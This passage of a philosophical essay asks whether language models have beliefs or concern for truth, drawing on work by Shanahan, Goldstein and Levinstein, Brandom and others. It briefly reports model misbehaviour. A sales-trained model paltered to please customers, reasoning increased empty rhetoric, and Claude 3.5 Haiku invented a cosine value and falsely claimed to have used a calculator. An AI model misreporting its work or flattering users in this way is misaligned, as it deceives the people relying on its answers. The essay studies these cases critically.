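However, facts such as Santa Anna's years in office do have an answer key. A developer can train a model on questions about them, rewarding correct answers and penalizing mistakes more than admissions of ignorance. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show that models with about the same knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that when models were trained to predict their own mistakes, the ability partly carried over to new subjects, so rewarding and penalizing answers in this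 way might also help with questions outside the key.

It is harder to see what would keep a model honest on questions without an answer key, such as whether a user's business plan is sound or who was to blame for a quarrel. Developers mostly have to rely on ratings for these questions, and raters can't easily spot mistakes. These are also the questions on which users most want a particular answer.

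Writing out more reasoning doesn't solve this problem by itself. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering in the sales and advice conversations, empty rhetoric increased by 20.9 percent and paltering by 11.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini had not been trained as a reasoning model, so newer models might do better. But reasoning can lead to a better sales pitch as easily as a better answer, depending on what the model's training and prompt reward.

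## Whether tracking facts amounts to belief or concern for truth

A sceptic could grant that language models track many facts, encode them in their activations and often use them to answer questions, and still think of a model as an unusually convenient encyclopaedia, which contains information about nearly every country in the world but has no beliefs about any of them.

### What an encyclopaedia lacks

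In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it's Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might say that they both knew. Shanahan accepts this as harmless shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But Bob understands that Alice will hear his answer and may come to believe it. He can also look the answer up, ask someone who knows, or argue about it, and BOT can't do any of these things.

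Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing where Burundi is. Someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't thereby know any fact about stars. This comparison is weaker now than it was in 2022, because Othello-GPT predicted the next move by encoding the board, and the nursery rhyme has nothing comparable to encode.

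His other condition is that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately when it gets evidence from the world, whatever is inside the network. A printed encyclopaedia can't do this. He thinks a bare language model can't either, but that larger systems built around one come closer. He considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its own model to match, and another that describes images, has its descriptions checked, and trains itself not to repeat its mistakes. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for these systems, but he remains wary, since an image model may write "This is a picture of a dog" because it has detected a kennel.

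In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having meant that a language model is nothing but a sequence predictor, which is how some readers understood him. He prefers to ask how people should use words such as "belief", and he finds that word increasingly appropriate as the systems become more sophisticated.

By this standard, the answer has changed since 2022 because chatbots now search the web and run programs. A coding agent that predicts a test will pass, then rewrites the code when the test fails, has responded to evidence from outside its training text. But it usually loses what it learned when the session ends.

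An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton makes this limitation look serious. If you believe something, you ought to give it up when you get strong evidence against it, and you can't be obliged to do what you can't do. So a state that a system can't revise isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model can change its answers within a conversation, even though its weights stay fixed. The states active during the conversation might then be beliefs, while the information stored in the weights is not. That would be an odd kind of believer, because it would have beliefs about a subject only while discussing it, whereas people keep theirs even when asleep.

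### Libraries and librarians

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines a more general version of the encyclopaedia comparison. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. A librarian, by contrast, has beliefs and intentions.

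Lederman and Mahowald don't think one obvious objection to the library view, that language models write new sentences, is enough to refute it. A photocopier that accidentally copies a page about Shakespeare still produces text about Shakespeare, because the marks come from what a biographer wrote. New sentences can inherit their meaning too. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but its words and pattern come from people.

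New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and uses the names to describe the picture.

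Lederman and Mahowald think a defender of the library view can't explain the names' meaning by appealing to the intentions of the raters, the developers, the user or the reader. To rule out the reader, they imagine frogs that croak something like "rain" only on nights before it rains. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word. Lederman and Mahowald find it simpler to suppose that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre.

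Defenders of the library view can also reply that the model introduced the name along with a description, in familiar words, that already picks out Robespierre. The name could get its reference from the description, much as *x* does in an algebra problem. But it is still unclear why the program's text should count as introducing a name at all, since that is normally something a person decides to do. So novel reference is some, but not very strong, evidence that models have intentions.

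### Theories of representation

Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of what it takes for a state to represent something, and check whether language models meet the conditions in those theories.

On informational theories, a state represents a fact only if it carries information about that fact, as smoke does about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske required the state to make the fact certain under suitable background conditions, while others require only that it make the fact more probable. Probes recover the board state from Othello-GPT's activations accurately enough to show that the activations easily meet the weaker requirement.

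Causal theories like Jerry Fodor's also require that the state help produce the system's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think Othello-GPT meets this condition too, because editing the encoded board changed its predicted moves to match.

Structural theories require relations among the states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with a few examples that described where the 1 was. Even when every example showed a position to the north or east, GPT-3 could correctly describe positions to the south and west. It also performed well when the researchers rotated the grids, which changed what the directions meant, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

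Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on what selection favoured it for. Toads have internal states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps weights that reduce prediction error, so Othello-GPT's encoding of the board has the function of tracking the board, because tracking it improved the model's predictions. Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas training adjusts the weights in a direction calculated to reduce error, but Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably think this difference doesn't affect the argument.

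Teleosemantic theories make it easier to show that a state represents something than to say what it represents. A state in a language model that appears to mark sentences as true may have survived training because it predicted what careful writers would say, so it may represent that rather than truth. The two interpretations agree on sentences about the capital of France but differ where careful writers share a mistake.

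Fodor also required mental representations to interact as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning, and the evidence for this is more mixed. When GPT-4 judged whether a home-made object was a mop, it gave more weight to the object's shape and use than to its maker's purpose, as people do. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the reversal curse and the impossible streets of Manhattan are evidence against language models meeting this requirement.

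They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them more fully. Few people would say that a vacuum cleaner believes the sofa is by the window, so belief must require something more.

### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the predictions we can already make from gravity. But if we know that a friend wants coffee and that she believes the café is open, we can predict where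 she will go, which nobody could do in practice from the physics of her brain.

Interpretationism has some attractions. People understood each other's beliefs long before they knew what brains were for, and creatures with very different insides could presumably have beliefs too. The view also gives a serious reason to think that language models have beliefs. It is much easier to predict a model's answer to a word problem by supposing that it understands the problem and wants to solve it than by calculating with billions of weights. Some of the model's failures don't fit that interpretation, just as a person's slips of the tongue don't fit her beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should count novel reference as evidence that models have beliefs, though they don't claim to have proved interpretationism itself.

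Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because beliefs and desires depend on each other. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. A system with no stable desires would then have no beliefs, however much it represented about the world. They don't think it matters that chatbots mostly produce text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs.

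In the published version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss coding agents, which break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. An interpretationist could naturally describe such an agent as believing that a file contains a bug and wanting to fix it. But a user sets the agent's goal, and the agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Following Raphaël Millière, they also describe the tendencies that post-training produces as shallow and dependent on the prompt. They leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires.

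They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs, since a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the changing answers, so the model believes one thing and says another.

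According to the second reply, a system that has the right answer and says whatever will please still has beliefs. But such a system also has exactly the kind of motive that the bullshit critics wanted to find, so anyone who uses this reply to defend models against the parrot critics concedes a good deal to Hicks and colleagues.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

Robert Brandom's philosophy of language leads to a different objection, which no discovery inside a network could answer. On his account, to claim something is to make a move in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. If you tell a neighbour that the bridge is safe, you commit yourself to what follows, for example that she can drive over it. She can ask for your reasons, and if they are bad, you lose your entitlement to the claim. Other people keep track of these commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

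Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this account to language models. He argues that a model's text enters the practice without the model itself entering it, because people decide whether the text is correct, answer for the consequences, and give the text whatever standing it has. In his view, a better model wouldn't change this. He acknowledges experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some success, but he regards these as evidence about causes, since a reliable report isn't yet a commitment that the system must justify or withdraw.

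His criterion is deliberately "not behavioral but positional". To meet it, a system must be in a position where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and no behavioural test can show that it is. He leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in that position.

Models have some of the abilities in Brandom's account. They can give a reason when challenged, say what follows from a claim, and withdraw it. The account also includes a social status, which they lack. It may well be that nobody can hold a chatbot responsible the way they hold a neighbour responsible, and if so, there is a good sense in which it doesn't vouch for what it writes.

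The account is less convincing when applied to belief. A dog waiting at the door seems to believe that someone is about to take it for a walk, although nobody will ever ask it for reasons. Oddly, the account also allows two identical systems to differ in whether they have beliefs, just because only one of them works in an institution that treats it as answerable. That difference matters to a court, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which system will correctly name a country's capital.

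### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since rain can fall without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what asserting the first half implies.

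In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested in *Assertion and Belief* whether language models recognize this link between assertion and belief. They used eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched on and off. A fictional speaker called Robin makes a statement such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model judges whether this makes sense. For comparison, she sometimes ends with an ordinary remark, "but that's okay", or a contradiction, "but it isn't". Across 200 topics, the models overall accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than the ordinary one and more often than the contradiction, which is the same order in which people rank them.

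Rewording the sentence generally didn't make it more acceptable to the models, so they weren't just recognizing a famous form of words. The researchers then kept the sentence but had Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet, because her teacher told her to, and add her own comment. This raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the ordinary sentence. So the models responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or just reading it aloud.

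Zheng and colleagues next examined whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin. They asked what she would say in twelve situations, and separately which situations she might be in if she had said various things. In one situation, she has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Most models predicted she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when told she had said exactly that, they often accepted this situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning on, each family of models accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations in which it had predicted she wouldn't say the sentence. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces.

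Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". The mismatch is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because people might show it too. Someone who hears a very odd remark has to explain it somehow, and may settle on a situation in which she would never have predicted the remark. The mentions of Moore suggest that the models recalled a rule, but, as the researchers warn, a reasoning trace may not show how a model reached its answer.

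The experiment also concerns Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. The models mostly expected her to assert what she believed, even when her evidence pointed the other way, so they have some grasp of the norm that speakers should be sincere, but they might still break it themselves. The shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained to please customers sometimes did so, in effect giving one half of Moore's sentence to the customer and the other half in a multiple-choice answer.

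### What would count as concern for truth?

Sincerity and concern for truth are different. A magazine fact-checker might find her job tedious and not care what the articles say, yet look up every date and mark whatever she can't confirm. Her employer has kept her on because she catches mistakes. Her brother, a conspiracy theorist, cares passionately about the truth but never checks a claim that supports his theory. Only the brother has concern for truth if it is an inner attitude, but only the fact-checker has it if it is a function that results from selection for accuracy, or a disposition to check, correct and abstain.

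Hicks and colleagues claim that ChatGPT can't care about truth because it can't care about anything, which assumes that caring is an inner attitude. If they are right that ChatGPT has no attitudes, its output is bullshit, but only in a sense that also covers the readings of an accurate bathroom scale, which doesn't care about truth either. An interpretationist would understand caring about truth as a stable desire to get things right that explains what the model does across many situations. On that view, whether the model produces bullshit depends on the same unsettled evidence about stability as whether it has beliefs.

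A Brandom-style account supports the critics less than they might expect, because a system that can't commit itself to a claim also can't abuse the trust that goes with commitment. Fenoglio describes hallucinations as fluent text that lacks entitlement, rather than as a failure of the machine. Critics would then have to direct the charge of bullshit at the people who present the text as information.

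Cappelen and Dever need the second standard, a function that comes from selection, to argue that ChatGPT acquired the aim of truth from its training. Hicks and colleagues also rely on it when they argue from the program's design that it aims only to convince. But selection for accurate internal states is different from selection for true statements. A con artist needs an excellent memory for facts, and years of practice may improve it without making him more honest. Likewise, the teleosemantic case that models represent the world doesn't show that their statements have the function of being true. By this standard, the bullshit charge is wrong about questions covered by training on checked answers, but it holds where raters rewarded whatever sounded right.

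This standard also makes concern for truth depend on a model's history. If two networks had exactly the same weights but only one had been trained on checked answers, only that one might count as aiming at truth. A user would have no reason to trust it more than the other, though a philosopher may still accept the distinction.

Users have most reason to care whether a model tends to check its claims, correct its errors and decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Fisher's definition of bullshit is close to this standard, because it depends on whether a system assesses a claim before making it. The tendency comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it. GPT-5-mini showed a good deal of it when it declined many questions that it would have got wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked it when it made up the value of a cosine and claimed to have used a calculator. By this standard, only some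 of a model's answers may be bullshit.

A skilful bullshitter is also careful in front of experts, so a model's disposition to be accurate has to hold even when the audience can't check the answer or would rather hear something else. A model that admitted ignorance in those cases and corrected mistakes that no user had noticed would not be a bullshitter in any sense that should worry its readers, whether or not it cared about the truth.

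The argument that models track facts doesn't require them to meet any of these standards. It concerns what a model encodes and uses, and even a con artist can know the facts without caring about telling the truth.
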